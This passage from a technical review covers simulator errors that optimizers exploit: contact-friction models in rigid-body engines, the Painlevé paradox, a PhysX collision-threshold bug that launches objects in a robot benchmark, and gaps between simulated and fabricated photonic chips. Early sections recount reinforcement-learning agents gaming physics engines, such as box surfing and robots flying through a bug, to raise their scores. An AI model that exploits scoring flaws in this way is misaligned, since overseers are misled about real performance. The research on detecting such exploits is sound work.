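Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error, also finds such errors. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which two teams used it to learn hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, an engine widely used in robotics research. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle, so that the ramps passed through the wall and the seekers couldn't use them. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it over to the hiders. The set-up let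 agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not standing on the ground, so surfing came from the rules for the agents' motors, not from an error in collision handling.

This weakens the suggestion that evolution alone explains the exploits. But reinforcement learning, like evolution, tries many behaviours and usually treats the simulator as a black box, so the case doesn't show whether a search that follows gradients through the simulator, as in optical design, would have found the same errors.

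*EC surprising us again* (2026), a post from a research group in Tsukuba, Japan, describes a student who used a genetic algorithm to evolve soft robots. The best score rose over the generations and then levelled off, as it would in a successful search. The supervisor knew that the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the best robot exploiting a bug in the physics simulation to fly away. The case is good evidence that a normal-looking score curve can hide an exploit. It is weak evidence about which part of an engine is at fault, because the post doesn't name the engine, explain the bug or describe a fix.

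### How common the exploits are

These reports cover several unrelated programs over more than thirty years, so the exploits are not limited to one engine. They don't show how often a search ends in an exploit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, as a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues selected 26. Neither collection counts the searches in which nothing strange happened, and many of the anecdotes don't involve physics.

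*An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) examined 885 bugs in software for AI-controlled robots. Of these, 657 concerned perception, interaction, control or simulation, and simulation was the largest of these four groups, with 230. This suggests that robot simulators contain many errors, but the counts don't show how many of those errors would raise a design's score.

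The lack of similar stories from optics or structural engineering is also weak evidence that those fields are free of exploits. The call for the 2018 collection went to mailing lists for digital evolution, which few designers of optical chips are likely to read. Exploits are also much easier to notice in a moving body, such as a robot that flies when it shouldn't, than in a resonator tuned to a numerical error, which looks like a good resonator. To estimate how often exploits occur in any of these fields, researchers would have to record every search, including the uneventful ones, and recompute each winning design with a shorter time step or a finer grid.

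## Comparisons and audits of contact and friction in rigid-body engines

Systematic tests of physics engines trace some of the largest errors to the shortcuts that engines take when they compute contact forces.

### The three laws of rigid contact

Perfectly rigid bodies do not deform, so an engine that assumes them cannot work out contact forces from how far the surfaces are squashed. As Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) explain in *Contact Models in Robotics*, it relies on three laws instead. Under the Signorini condition, two bodies cannot enter each other, a contact can push them apart but not pull them together, and the force is zero once they separate. Let N be the push during one time step, measured as an impulse (force times time), and let v be the speed at which the surfaces separate at the end of the step. Then

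N ≥ 0, v ≥ 0, Nv = 0.

Coulomb's law limits friction to μN, where μ is the friction coefficient. Under the third law, the maximum dissipation principle, friction at a sliding contact removes as much energy as Coulomb's limit allows, so it has magnitude μN and points directly against the sliding.

The first condition is a complementarity condition, meaning that at least one of two non-negative quantities must be zero. For a 1 kg ball that reaches the floor at 2 metres per second, v = −2 + N. If N were zero, v would be −2 and the ball would enter the floor, so v must be zero and N must be 2. The ball therefore stops, and an engine needs an extra rule to make it bounce.

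Friction and multiple contacts make the problem much harder. Each contact can stick, slide or separate. The engine can't determine which without computing the motion, but the motion depends on which one happens. Twenty contacts allow about 3.5 billion combinations. Together the three laws form a nonlinear complementarity problem, which is not convex, so standard optimization methods don't apply directly.

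Contact forces can have many solutions even for a body at rest. For example, a rigid table on four legs stands still under infinitely many combinations of leg forces. Le Lidec and colleagues found that solvers that handle one contact at a time often return forces that stretch or squeeze a resting cube. These forces don't change the motion, but they would affect any score that includes contact forces.

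### Painlevé's rod

The laws of rigid-body contact and friction sometimes have no solution, or several that lead to different motions. In papers from 1895 onward, the French mathematician Paul Painlevé showed this with a rod whose lower end slides along the floor. The effect is named after him, although *The Painleve paradox in contact mechanics* (2016) notes that Jellett had found it earlier.

Suppose a uniform rod of mass m leans at an angle θ to the floor, and its tip slides forward with the rest of the rod trailing behind. Let N now be the upward force on the tip, and let b be the vertical acceleration that the tip would have without any contact force. Newton's laws give the tip's actual vertical acceleration as

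a = pN/m + b, where p = 1 + 3cos²θ − 3μ sin θ cos θ.

The first two terms of p are positive because the upward force lifts the rod and turns its tip upward. The last term is negative because friction turns the tip down into the floor. If μ is large enough, p is negative, and pushing up on the tip makes it accelerate downward.

For a 1 kg rod with tan θ = 2 (θ is about 63 degrees) and μ = 1.5, p is −0.2. If the rod is not rotating, b is −9.8 m/s². The tip then accelerates into the floor when N = 0, and any positive N increases that acceleration, so no force satisfies the laws. If the rod rotates fast enough to make b equal to 2 m/s², there are two solutions: N is zero and the tip lifts off, or N is 10 newtons and the tip stays on the floor.

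For a uniform rod this requires μ to exceed 4/3, which *The Painleve paradox in contact mechanics* calls unrealistically large for something like a pencil on anything but the coarsest sandpaper. But the threshold depends on how the mass is distributed. If the rod's moment of inertia about its centre is k times its mass times the square of half its length, the threshold is

μ = 2√(k(1 + k)).

A uniform rod has k = 1/3. Concentrating the mass near the middle until k is 0.05 lowers the threshold to 0.46, an ordinary coefficient of friction. An optimizer that can redistribute a limb's mass could therefore reach the paradox with ordinary materials. *The Geometry of the Painlevé paradox* (2021) cites an experimental investigation of the paradox in a robotic system.

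Real rods bend slightly, so the paradox is a fault of the rigid model. Engines avoid the case with no solution by computing an impulse for each time step, which can stop the tip suddenly, as if it had hit something. When there are two solutions, the engine's algorithm determines which one the simulated rod follows.

### What engines give up

Most engines solve an easier problem that drops or weakens at least one of the laws. Le Lidec and colleagues sort the common choices as follows.

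| Contact model | Used in | What it gives up | Effect on a sliding body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction pyramid | ODE, Bullet, PhysX, DART | Equal friction in all directions | It veers sideways |
| Convex approximation | MuJoCo, Drake | The Signorini condition | It hovers above the surface |
| RaiSim's model | RaiSim | Maximum dissipation | It loses too little energy |
| All three laws | Research solvers | Nothing, but the solver may not converge | Correct if the solver converges |

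The pyramid replaces the limit on total friction with separate limits along two axes. Friction along the diagonals, at the pyramid's corners, can then be √2 times as strong as Coulomb's law allows. The dissipation principle favors forces near these corners, so the computed friction no longer points directly against the motion.

MuJoCo's approximation turns contact into a convex problem with exactly one solution, which the program can find quickly. Its developers wanted this property: the MuJoCo website describes the engine as the first full-featured simulator designed from the start for model-based optimization, especially through contacts. The price is that a sliding body can feel a contact force while it is moving away from the surface. It ends up floating at a height of

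time step × μ × sliding speed.

With a time step of 2 milliseconds, a friction coefficient μ of 0.5 and a speed of 1 metre per second, the gap is 1 millimetre. Halving the time step halves the gap.

MuJoCo also makes every contact slightly soft, so it removes an overlap between two bodies gradually over several steps. Real materials are soft too, but Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo's softness is set to help the numerical method, not to match any material. The softness also acts along the contact surface, which weakens dry friction. In their simulations of a standing four-legged robot, feet slid back and forth on the floor when they should have stayed still.

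PhysX treats contact as hard. If two bodies overlap at the start of a step, it pushes them apart within that step, at a speed equal to the depth divided by the length of the step, up to a user-set limit. This works well for overlap caused by motion. A body moving at 0.2 metres per second sinks in by at most 0.8 millimetres during a 4-millisecond step, and is pushed out at 0.2 metres per second. But if a step starts with an overlap of 21.5 millimetres, the same rule gives 5.4 metres per second, and the body gains energy that no physical force supplied. Shortening the time step is the usual check for numerical error, but here a 2-millisecond step would double the speed.

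### Comparing engines with one another

Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015), in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX on identical models. They ran each engine with a time step of 1/64 of a millisecond and used the result as that engine's reference. They then measured how far the bodies drifted from the reference over short periods with longer steps, up to 32 milliseconds. This estimates the error from the time step but not the model-form error, because each reference uses the engine's own contact model.

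MuJoCo was the most consistent on all four test systems, often by orders of magnitude. PhysX and Havok were the least consistent. Both left out Coriolis forces, which affect rotating bodies, to keep simulations stable. In a separate test, a robot hand held a capsule while the arm swung about. The longest time step at which the hand kept its grip was 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, 1/4 in ODE and 1/32 in Bullet. Every engine held the capsule when the step was short enough, so each engine's physics predicted a firm grip. With longer steps, the researchers write, the engines effectively simulate a different physics.

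The three researchers developed MuJoCo, as they disclose, and the test favours an engine built for robots. They used only spheres, capsules and a flat floor, which avoids most of the difficulties of collision detection. The results are for the engines as they were in 2015, but they show how much one grasp can depend on a numerical setting.

Le Lidec and colleagues implemented the competing contact solvers in one framework, with the same collision detection and robot models, so that differences in these would not confuse the comparison. A cube sliding across a plane lost energy at the correct rate only when the solver enforced all three contact laws. With the convex approximation, the cube bounced, and the error in its path grew in proportion to the time step. When a 1,000 kg cube was stacked on a 1-gram cube, solvers that treat one contact at a time, including RaiSim's, failed, while solvers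 that treat all contacts together handled the stack.

They then had a four-legged robot walk under a controller that replans continuously. On flat ground with μ = 0.9, where the feet mostly stick, the contact model made almost no difference to the robot's speed. On slippery ground with μ = 0.3 and bumps of about 10 centimetres, the speeds under different contact models soon diverged. Good performance on easy ground may therefore be little evidence that an engine simulates a sliding gait well, and an optimizer is free to choose such a gait.

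### Comparing engines with real impacts

Engines could agree with one another and all be wrong. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared three engines with 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They started each simulation from the cube's measured state and adjusted three contact parameters in each engine to minimize the average error.

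| Engine | Mean position error (% of cube width) | Mean rotation error (degrees) | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5 | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5 | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7 | 0.22 |

These are good results for a tumbling cube, and the researchers conclude that modern engines capture most of the motion. They found the same for 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, in the 50 milliseconds around each landing. This counts against the view that rigid-body engines are simply unreliable.

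The errors varied widely around these averages, however, with a standard deviation in rotation error of about 20 degrees in every engine. Sometimes the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two came to rest on different faces. Every engine did badly on several of the tosses, and the researchers found no property that clearly distinguished these tosses, except that they often involved an edge or corner hitting the table with friction. Shortening the time step did not help, which suggests that model-form error was the cause.

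A tilt test on the real cube and table gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, but the best-fitting values ranged from 0.10 to 0.36 across the engines, so the fitted friction probably compensated for other errors in each engine's contact model.

*Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (Collins, Brown and colleagues, 2020) also compared simulations with reality, reproducing ten simple tasks recorded on a real robot arm in five engines, three of them versions of Bullet. With default settings, PyBullet had the smallest error on three tasks, but on two tasks with rolling objects its error was about 491 and 503, while no other engine's error exceeded 0.61. After the researchers tuned 31 parameters, PyBullet became the most accurate engine on both rolling tasks, with errors of 0.051 and 0.055. An optimizer rewarded for rolling an object a long way would have scored extremely well in the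 untuned version.

### The SimuGuard audit

In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for contact errors in the tests that researchers use to rank robot policies. They mainly studied RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks that runs on PhysX with a 4-millisecond step. Their tool, SimuGuard, records every body and contact at every step. It flags a contact artifact when an object in contact with something starts to move faster than gravity or the robot's push can explain. It can also replay an episode exactly, or change one setting just before the artifact while keeping the robot's recorded actions the same.

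In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA places a can in a basket and lets go. Within a single step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot isn't touching it. The can flies out and the benchmark records a failure. The 10-gram can has gained 2.4 joules, enough to lift it about 25 metres.

LingBot-VA failed 44 times on five tasks that involve baskets or stacked bowls, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of its 146 failures did. A second policy, HyVLA, had artifacts in 6 of its 10 failures on the same five tasks. RoboTwin's scripted robot is given every object's exact position, but it still failed to put the can in the basket in 22 starting scenes, and 16 of those attempts contained an artifact. The benchmark skips any scene in which the scripted robot fails, so the artifacts also affected which scenes the policies were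 tested on.

To check the detector, five robotics engineers watched 60 clips of the can task without knowing where they came from. They judged the motion implausible in 37 of the 40 clips it had flagged and in none of the other 20. The detector was much less reliable on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, where fewer than a third of its flags were real artifacts.

### A threshold in the collision code

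In the episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, PhysX typically computed an overlap of 21.5 millimetres between the can and the basket wall at the moment of launch. The two pieces were in fact typically 15 millimetres apart, and the can moved less than a millimetre during the step, so there was no overlap to remove.

PhysX finds the distance between two convex pieces with an algorithm that narrows down their closest points by examining triangles. It discards triangles that are too small or thin to give a reliable answer. In version 5.3.1, which RoboTwin uses, it discards a triangle if

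(2 × area)² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. The limit does not scale with the size of the objects, and a right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres already falls below it. Small pieces of a thin wall produce such triangles. The algorithm then stops early with the wrong points, and the engine measures the contact from the far side of the wall. It reports the gap plus the thickness of the wall as if the sum were an overlap.

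Version 5.4.0 lowered the limit to 2⁻⁴⁶, which reduces the critical side length to about a third of a millimetre. Zhou and colleagues ran the collision code on 20 recorded false contacts. All 20 appeared with the old limit and none with the new one, while four real contacts kept the same depth.

They then changed only this constant in RoboTwin's engine and reran the policies. On the five tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, against 89 in the released engine, and episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to zero. The improvement in success is not conclusive on its own. Of the 83 starting scenes scored in both versions, 8 led to success only in the repaired engine and 2 only in the released one, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. HyVLA's results are stronger evidence, with 290 successes in 300 episodes against 269. On 39 other tasks,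 LingBot-VA's success rate hardly changed, with 719 successes in 780 episodes against 721, so the error was confined to a few shapes.

The repair also brought the ranking of five policies closer to their ranking on a real robot. The released engine ranked HyVLA first, although HyVLA came fourth on the robot. But each policy had only 30 real trials, and the top four each succeeded in 20 to 24 of them, so their true order is uncertain.

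A cruder repair, which throughout each run limited the speed at which PhysX separates bodies, helped with the can and the bowls but lowered LingBot-VA's success rate at placing other objects in a basket from 90% to 50%.

### Throwing the can on purpose

Zhou and colleagues also tested how engines respond to an actual overlap. With no robot present, they placed the same can at rest in 300 positions in and around the basket wall and floor, nearly all overlapping the basket. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 metre per second and travelled at least 4 centimetres.

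| Engine and setting | Thrown | Exit speed (m/s) | Distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 | 155 |
| PhysX, can ten times as heavy | 90% | 6.86 | 73 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 | 200 |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 10 |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 | 2.8 |
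| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 | 3.8 |

More solver iterations nearly doubled the exit speed, because the solver then enforced the one-step removal more exactly. Raising the number of iterations to make the simulation more accurate would therefore have made this error larger. Settings also explain part of the difference between the engines. MuJoCo threw the can far more often when its contacts were stiffer. Bullet pushed the can out of a 20-millimetre overlap at about 1 metre per second by default, but at 10 metres per second with stronger error correction.

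MuJoCo can report false overlaps too. In one episode of the LIBERO benchmark, it reported that a mug and a microwave part overlapped by 243 millimetres, while its own distance calculation gave 1.4 millimetres. The mug left the gripper at only 1.6 metres per second, because MuJoCo removes overlaps gradually. The audit found artifacts in 2 of 400 episodes on LIBERO and 5 of 300 on RoboCasa, which also uses MuJoCo, and none of them threw an object faster than this. A third of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting scenes also had objects sunk into the floor or table, by up to 38 millimetres. These objects popped out and came to rest before the policy acted, and the scores hardly changed.

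### Why average tests miss these errors

The launched can is a physical example of the one bad design in a million. A replay of that episode ran for 60,922 steps, so a jump of 22 metres per second would add less than 0.0004 metres per second to the average error per step. Over all 50 tasks, fewer than 4% of LingBot-VA's episodes contained an artifact. Dropping spheres and capsules on a flat floor, as Erez and colleagues did, would never produce the thin pieces that trigger the artifact.

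The error also begins abruptly. In the stress test with RoboTwin's settings, the typical exit speed was 0.13 metres per second for overlaps of less than 10 millimetres and 9.4 for deeper ones. One of the triangles that caused a false contact was only about 0.3% below the limit. Two nearly identical placements can therefore have very different outcomes, and we learn little about one by testing the other. *Predictable behavior during contact simulation* compares four engines on whether small changes at the start lead to predictable changes in the result, because methods that learn by repeated trials work best when they do.

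Gradient search would probably miss this jump and other isolated bugs. MuJoCo's hovering error is small but grows smoothly with sliding speed, so an optimizer could follow the gradient to it.

Zhou and colleagues studied how engines score finished policies, not how policies learn, so their audit establishes the error but does not show policies learning to exploit it. Usually the artifact made a good placement look like a failure. But 19 of LingBot-VA's successes on the five tasks also contained the artifact, and in some of these the can flew up and landed back in the basket. When the researchers replayed those 19 episodes and briefly limited the speed at which the engine pushed the object away, 10 of them failed. The benchmark had therefore counted some launches as successes, and training a policy on that score in the unrepaired engine could have reinforced them.

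## Measurements of fabricated nanophotonic devices

Researchers who optimize optical chips usually build them, so for many designs we can compare simulated performance with measured performance. Most of the published chips do the job they were designed for, but they lose more light than the simulation predicts. The evidence suggests that the extra loss comes mainly from small errors in the shape of the finished chip, although a few optimized designs owe part of their simulated performance to errors in the solver.

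### The task and its units

A waveguide is a strip of silicon that carries light along a chip. In the 2015 splitter designed by Piggott and colleagues, one waveguide leads into a small square and two lead out. An optimizer arranges silicon within the square so that 1300-nanometre light leaves through one output and 1550-nanometre light through the other. The design target was to send more than 90% of the power to the correct output and less than 1% to the wrong one.

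Engineers express such results in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of a power ratio. Insertion loss compares the power that enters the device with the power that reaches the intended port. A loss of 1 dB means that 79% arrives, 3 dB means 50%, and 10 dB means 10%. Crosstalk is the power that reaches a wrong port; −10 dB means 10% and −20 dB means 1%.

The finished splitters lost 2 to 4 dB, so between 40% and 63% of the light arrived. Their contrast was 12 to 17 dB, meaning the correct port received 16 to 50 times as much power as the wrong one.

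### From grey material to a binary layout

Piggott and colleagues began with a hypothetical material whose permittivity could take any value between those of air and silicon, much as the density method does for structures. To find a starting point, they fixed the fields at the ports to meet the specification, let the fields violate Maxwell's equations, and then minimized the violation. From there they enforced the equations exactly and followed the gradient to improve the design.

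In the next stage they switched to a level set, a smooth function over the square whose sign determines the material at each point. The boundary between materials lies where the function is zero, so holes can merge or split while the function changes gradually. In the last stage they optimized for ten wavelengths instead of two. Shrinking every feature of a device by 1% shifts its response to wavelengths 1% shorter, so a design that works over a broad band should also tolerate small errors in size. The whole search took about 36 hours on one server.

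As with the heated plate, switching to two materials can ruin a design that depends on intermediate ones. Su, Piggott and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse design and demonstration of a compact on-chip narrowband three-channel wavelength demultiplexer*, added a push toward the extremes after each gradient step. If z is the value of a pixel, from 0 (glass) to 1 (silicon), the simplest version replaces it with

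½ + (z − ½)/(1 − 2k),

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. With k = 0.01, the distance from ½ grows by 2% a round, so a pixel at 0.57 reaches 1 after about 100 rounds unless the gradient pushes it back. This rule produced many tiny features, so they also made the push depend on the average of the surrounding pixels.

### Simulated and measured losses

The device that Su and colleagues designed this way separates three wavelengths only 40 nanometres apart. Their abstract compares a simulated loss of 1.55 dB with a measured loss of 2.29 dB, but the measured figure is for the best of the three channels. In each channel, the measured loss is 0.9 to 1.3 dB higher than the simulated loss. The upper limit on crosstalk rose from −15 dB in simulation to −10.7 dB in measurement, or from 3% of the light to 9%.

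In *Inverse-designed photonics for semiconductor foundries*, Piggott, Ma and colleagues (2019) had a commercial foundry make the same three-channel design and three other devices. Two more recent projects also give directly comparable figures. In *Inverse-designed photonic interfaces beyond eigenmode expansion limits*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built couplers that pass light between a lithium niobate chip and two kinds of optical fibre. In *Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a two-wavelength splitter.

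| Device | Simulated loss (dB) | Measured loss (dB) | Light delivered, simulated | Light delivered, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-channel splitter, university laboratory, 1500 nm channel | 1.56 | 2.82 | 70% | 52% |
| Same, 1540 nm channel | 1.68 | 2.55 | 68% | 56% |
| Same, 1580 nm channel | 1.35 | 2.29 | 73% | 59% |
| Three-channel splitter, commercial foundry, 1500 nm channel | 1.56 | 3.0 | 70% | 50% |
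| Same, 1540 nm channel | 1.68 | 3.1 | 68% | 49% |
| Same, 1580 nm channel | 1.35 | 1.2 | 73% | 76% |
| Coupler to a lensed fibre | 1.0 | 3.0 | 79% | 50% |
| Coupler to a high-aperture fibre | 1.0 | 3.5 | 79% | 45% |
| Two-wavelength splitter, 1550 nm | 0.81 | 0.60 | 83% | 87% |
| Same, 1310 nm | 0.34 | 2.91 | 92% | 51% |

The simulated figures for the foundry chip are the 2017 figures for the same design. In eight of the ten rows, the device delivers less light than the simulation predicted, and in the worst case it delivers little more than half as much. None of the devices fails outright. In the other two rows, the device did slightly better than the simulation, and for the foundry chip the difference is within the measurement uncertainty of 0.6 dB.

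Simpler devices came closer to their targets. Piggott, Petykiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Fabrication-constrained nanophotonic inverse design*, limited how sharply the boundaries of a three-way power splitter could curve. They designed for at least 95% efficiency and measured an average of 86%. The foundry's version of this splitter was 91% efficient.

### Separating the chip from the solver

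The fabricated three-channel splitter's channels peaked at 1471, 1512 and 1551 nanometres, about 29 nanometres below their design wavelengths. The losses in the table are for these shifted peaks. Light of 1500 nanometres, which was meant for the first channel, is closer to the second channel's peak, so most of it would probably leave by the wrong port.

This shift probably came from manufacture, although the solver could have produced a similar one. Su and colleagues optimized on a 40-nanometre grid, which has only about 11 points per wavelength in silicon. At that spacing, a simple one-dimensional scheme gets the phase wrong by about 1.3%. An error of that size would move a channel by roughly 20 nanometres in the direction they measured. But a second simulation of the finished layout, with a different method, still put the channels at the design wavelengths, and the same layout gave correct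 channels when the foundry made it and shifted ones when the other manufacturer did. Su and colleagues attribute the shift to slight errors in etching.

The researchers also take the close agreement between four identically made chips as a sign that the design tolerates fabrication errors. But the four chips went through the same process, so they could all have the same error, and the channels did shift on all of them. Another of the foundry's devices, a coupler meant to split light equally at 1545 nanometres, worked best at about 1505. The researchers attribute this to fabrication too, but they have no version from a second manufacturer to compare it with.

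As a control, Shang and colleagues measured a plain, unoptimized waveguide on the same chip as their couplers. With the lensed fibre, the simulation implies a loss of about 3 dB for the plain waveguide, but they measured 4.6 dB. This 1.6 dB gap is nearly as large as the optimized coupler's 2 dB gap, so most of the shortfall probably has nothing to do with optimization. With the high-aperture fibre, the plain waveguide was only about 0.3 dB worse than predicted, while the optimized coupler was 2.5 dB worse. Simulated edge errors of 43 nanometres explain only about 0.25 dB of this shortfall. Shang and colleagues suggest rough chip edges, misaligned fibres and badly formed small features as further causes, but they have not measured how much each contributes.

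Different simulation programs give very similar results for a given shape. Stockinger, Šimić and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Design of Integrated Photonic Components for Visible-Light Applications*, designed seven components with one program and simulated them again with two others. These checks included the variation of refractive index with wavelength, which the original simulations had left out. They report excellent agreement for all seven. On the finished chips, a wavelength splitter and a polarization splitter performed worse than simulated at some settings, and microscope images showed that features had shrunk.

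Stockinger and colleagues also compared a waveguide crossing found by gradient search with a conventional one that they had tuned by particle swarm, a method that uses only scores. The swarm ran 1,000 simulations with an approximate solver. Both crossings performed about equally well in full simulations, so the swarm had not found an obvious solver error. This is some evidence that the good record of optics does not depend entirely on gradient search, although the swarm adjusted only a conventional shape.

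### Using a second solver as referee

Programs that use the same numerical method can share its errors, so a stricter check uses a different method. Lio, Caputo and colleagues (2026) required this check in *An Agent-Driven, Cross-Validated Inverse-Design Pipeline for Dielectric Metasurfaces*. An AI coding agent sets up and launches each optimization, and an ordinary gradient method changes the design. The solver used during optimization represents the pattern and the fields as sums of a limited number of waves. A second solver, which steps the fields through time on a grid, then recomputes each design's efficiency before the agent may report the design. If the two efficiencies differ by more than three percentage points, the agent has to find out why.

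One design was a silicon grating that deflects light by 50 degrees. For one of the two polarizations, the solver inside the search predicted an efficiency of 67.9%, about five percentage points more than the referee. The standard convergence test did not reveal this error, because keeping more waves changed the overall score by only 1.1%, and designers usually accept a change of 2% to 3%. But the error was shrinking slowly, from 5.1 points with 561 waves to 3.6 with 1,065 and 0.8 with 3,525.

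By the definition used here, those five points are a small exploit. Lio and colleagues warn that an optimizer can favour shapes whose numerical error raises the score, and that nobody can detect this with that solver alone. They do not show that this happened with the grating, which would require comparing its error with the errors on gratings that the search did not choose.

Coarse grids can cause similar problems. In *From Fabrication Disorder to Quantum-Protocol Yield in Inverse-Designed Silicon Photonic Beam Splitters*, Letty, Islam and Qarony (2026) optimized a coupler to split 1326-nanometre light equally between two outputs. One output received 49.6% of the transmitted light on the grid used for the search, but only 47.0% on a finer grid. The search had tuned the coupler to the coarse grid, and the coupler really split light equally at a wavelength about 8 nanometres shorter.

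An error of three points would hardly matter in most devices, but this coupler is meant to make pairs of photons interfere. If r is the fraction of light that takes one output, the quality of the interference is at most

2r(1 − r) / [r² + (1 − r)²].

Keeping this above 0.99 requires r to stay within 3.5 percentage points of one half, and the grid error takes up most of that margin. In 100 simulations with random fabrication errors, 68% of the couplers met the requirement. Letty and colleagues estimate that about 90% would have met it if the splitting had been centred correctly.

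Designs with sharp resonances are even harder to transfer. Lio and colleagues' agent designed a grating with a quality factor Q of about 1,000, so its resonance is only about 1.5 nanometres wide. The two solvers placed the resonance 0.67 nanometres apart, a difference of 0.04%. Although this agreement is excellent, an ordinary resonance centred at one solver's peak would respond at only 57% of its full strength at the other's. A fabrication shift of 29 nanometres, like the one in the three-channel splitter, would be almost 20 times the resonance's width.

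The time-stepping solver used to check designs can also be wrong. When the grating's period or half-period was not a whole number of grid cells, the solver did not preserve the grating's symmetry and gave Q values of 1,292 and 1,908, compared with 998 and 971 on grids that fitted. In a separate attempt to design a resonance in green light, the narrow peaks in the first results were mostly artifacts, and the agent abandoned the design.

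Designers of metasurfaces, which are flat surfaces covered with tiny structures that steer light, often save time by simulating each structure as if identical copies surrounded it, but in a lens the neighbours differ. For one lens, Lio and colleagues found that this approximation predicted 81.7% of the light would reach the focus, while a simulation of the whole lens gave 77.3%. For a more weakly focusing lens, whose structures vary more gradually, the approximation gave 88.4% and the full simulation 90.1%. They built none of these devices, so their work tests the solvers but not whether the designs transfer to fabricated devices.

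### The ceiling on false gains

A passive device cannot send out more light than it receives. If a splitter actually delivers 90% of the light, a simulator that conserves energy can overestimate that figure by at most ten percentage points. The limit is tightest for good designs, which is where an optimizer usually ends up. No such limit applied to the simulator's error for the launched can in the robot benchmark.

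Energy conservation is also easy to check. In a lossless device, the transmitted and reflected power must add up to the input power, and Lio and colleagues require this to within 1% on every run. The check does not detect light that the solver assigns to the wrong port, and the overrated grating passed it. The 100% ceiling does not ensure that designs are ranked correctly either, since a solver could still score a splitter at 90% when it really delivers 10%. For some goals, such as the field strength inside a resonator, the ceiling does not apply.

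Researchers can compute tighter limits for particular tasks. *Bounds as blueprints* (2025) outlines the usual method, which searches over fields instead of shapes. Divide the design region into small cells. Let pᵢ be the polarization in cell i, the material's response to light, and let Eᵢ be the electric field there. If the cell contains silicon, pᵢ = χEᵢ, where χ is a known constant. If it is empty, pᵢ = 0. Both cases satisfy

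pᵢ*(χEᵢ − pᵢ) = 0,

where the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. This equation expresses a balance of power in the cell, and it no longer mentions the layout. The field Eᵢ is the incoming field plus a weighted sum of the responses of all the cells, so the equation is quadratic in the unknowns.

Finding the best fields exactly is still too hard, but finding an upper limit on the score is easier. One can add any multiples of the real and imaginary parts of these left-hand sides to the score, then maximize the total over all values of pᵢ, including values that no device could produce. The added terms are zero for every possible device, so the maximum is at least as high as the best device's score. The program then looks for the multiples that make this maximum as low as possible.

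According to *Bounds as blueprints*, optimized designs often come close to the performance limits. *Fundamental limits in photonics and electromagnetics* (2026) proposes software that would automatically compute a limit for any design problem. Reaching the limit would certify a design, and a remaining gap would prompt more searching. The method does not yet handle problems of industrial size. A simulated score above a correct limit must be wrong, but this check would not catch a false score below the limit. A limit computed on the same coarse grid as the design also contains the same numerical error, so it could miss an exploit of that grid.

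### How much a small error of shape can cost

Park and colleagues measured how much a defect's effect depends on its position. They trained a neural network on 2,200 splitter designs and used it to estimate which parts of a layout most affect transmission. Then they built copies of one splitter with small gaps filled in. Each edit covered about 0.03 square micrometres, the area of three 100-nanometre-wide squares.

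| Place of the edit | Extra loss at 1550 nm, simulated (dB) | Measured (dB) | Extra loss at 1310 nm, simulated (dB) | Measured (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive region | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| Sensitive region 1 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 1.32 | 1.24 |
| Sensitive region 2 | 1.47 | 3.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Sensitive region 3 | 0.35 | 2.34 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

At 1550 nanometres, filling the gap in the insensitive region reduced the transmitted light by 7%, while filling the same area in region 2 reduced it by 57%. The measurements at this wavelength do not quite preserve the order that the simulations predicted, although Park and colleagues say that they do. The edit to region 1 did slightly less harm than the edit to the insensitive region, and the edit to region 3 did far more harm than predicted. At 1310 nanometres, the unedited splitter lost 2.6 dB more than predicted, a larger effect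 than any of the edits had at that wavelength.

Fabrication produces errors of this kind systematically. *Versatile Sleeve-and-Bulk Fabrication of Inversely Designed Nanophotonic Structures* (Mai, Sarode and colleagues, 2026) reports how much etching enlarges holes in gallium arsenide. For one etching time, a hole written with radius r came out with a radius of about 0.87r + 14 nanometres, so a 40-nanometre radius grows by about 9 nanometres and a 100-nanometre radius by about 1. The paper's process corrects small holes in advance and etches the outlines of large ones separately. Images of three different designs made this way matched the intended layouts by more than 90%. But a 90% match could still include a filled gap like the one in region 2, so it is weak evidence of how the device will perform.

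Optimizing a design for perfect fabrication can make it unusually sensitive to ordinary errors, as happened with the truss columns. Lio and colleagues' most efficient grating had a simulated efficiency of 81%, which fell to 61% when its edges moved by 10 nanometres. They then optimized for the worst of three versions, with edges moved inward, moved outward and left in place. The new grating had a nominal efficiency of about 74%, which never fell below 68% when the edges moved by up to 10 nanometres.

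### Models of the factory

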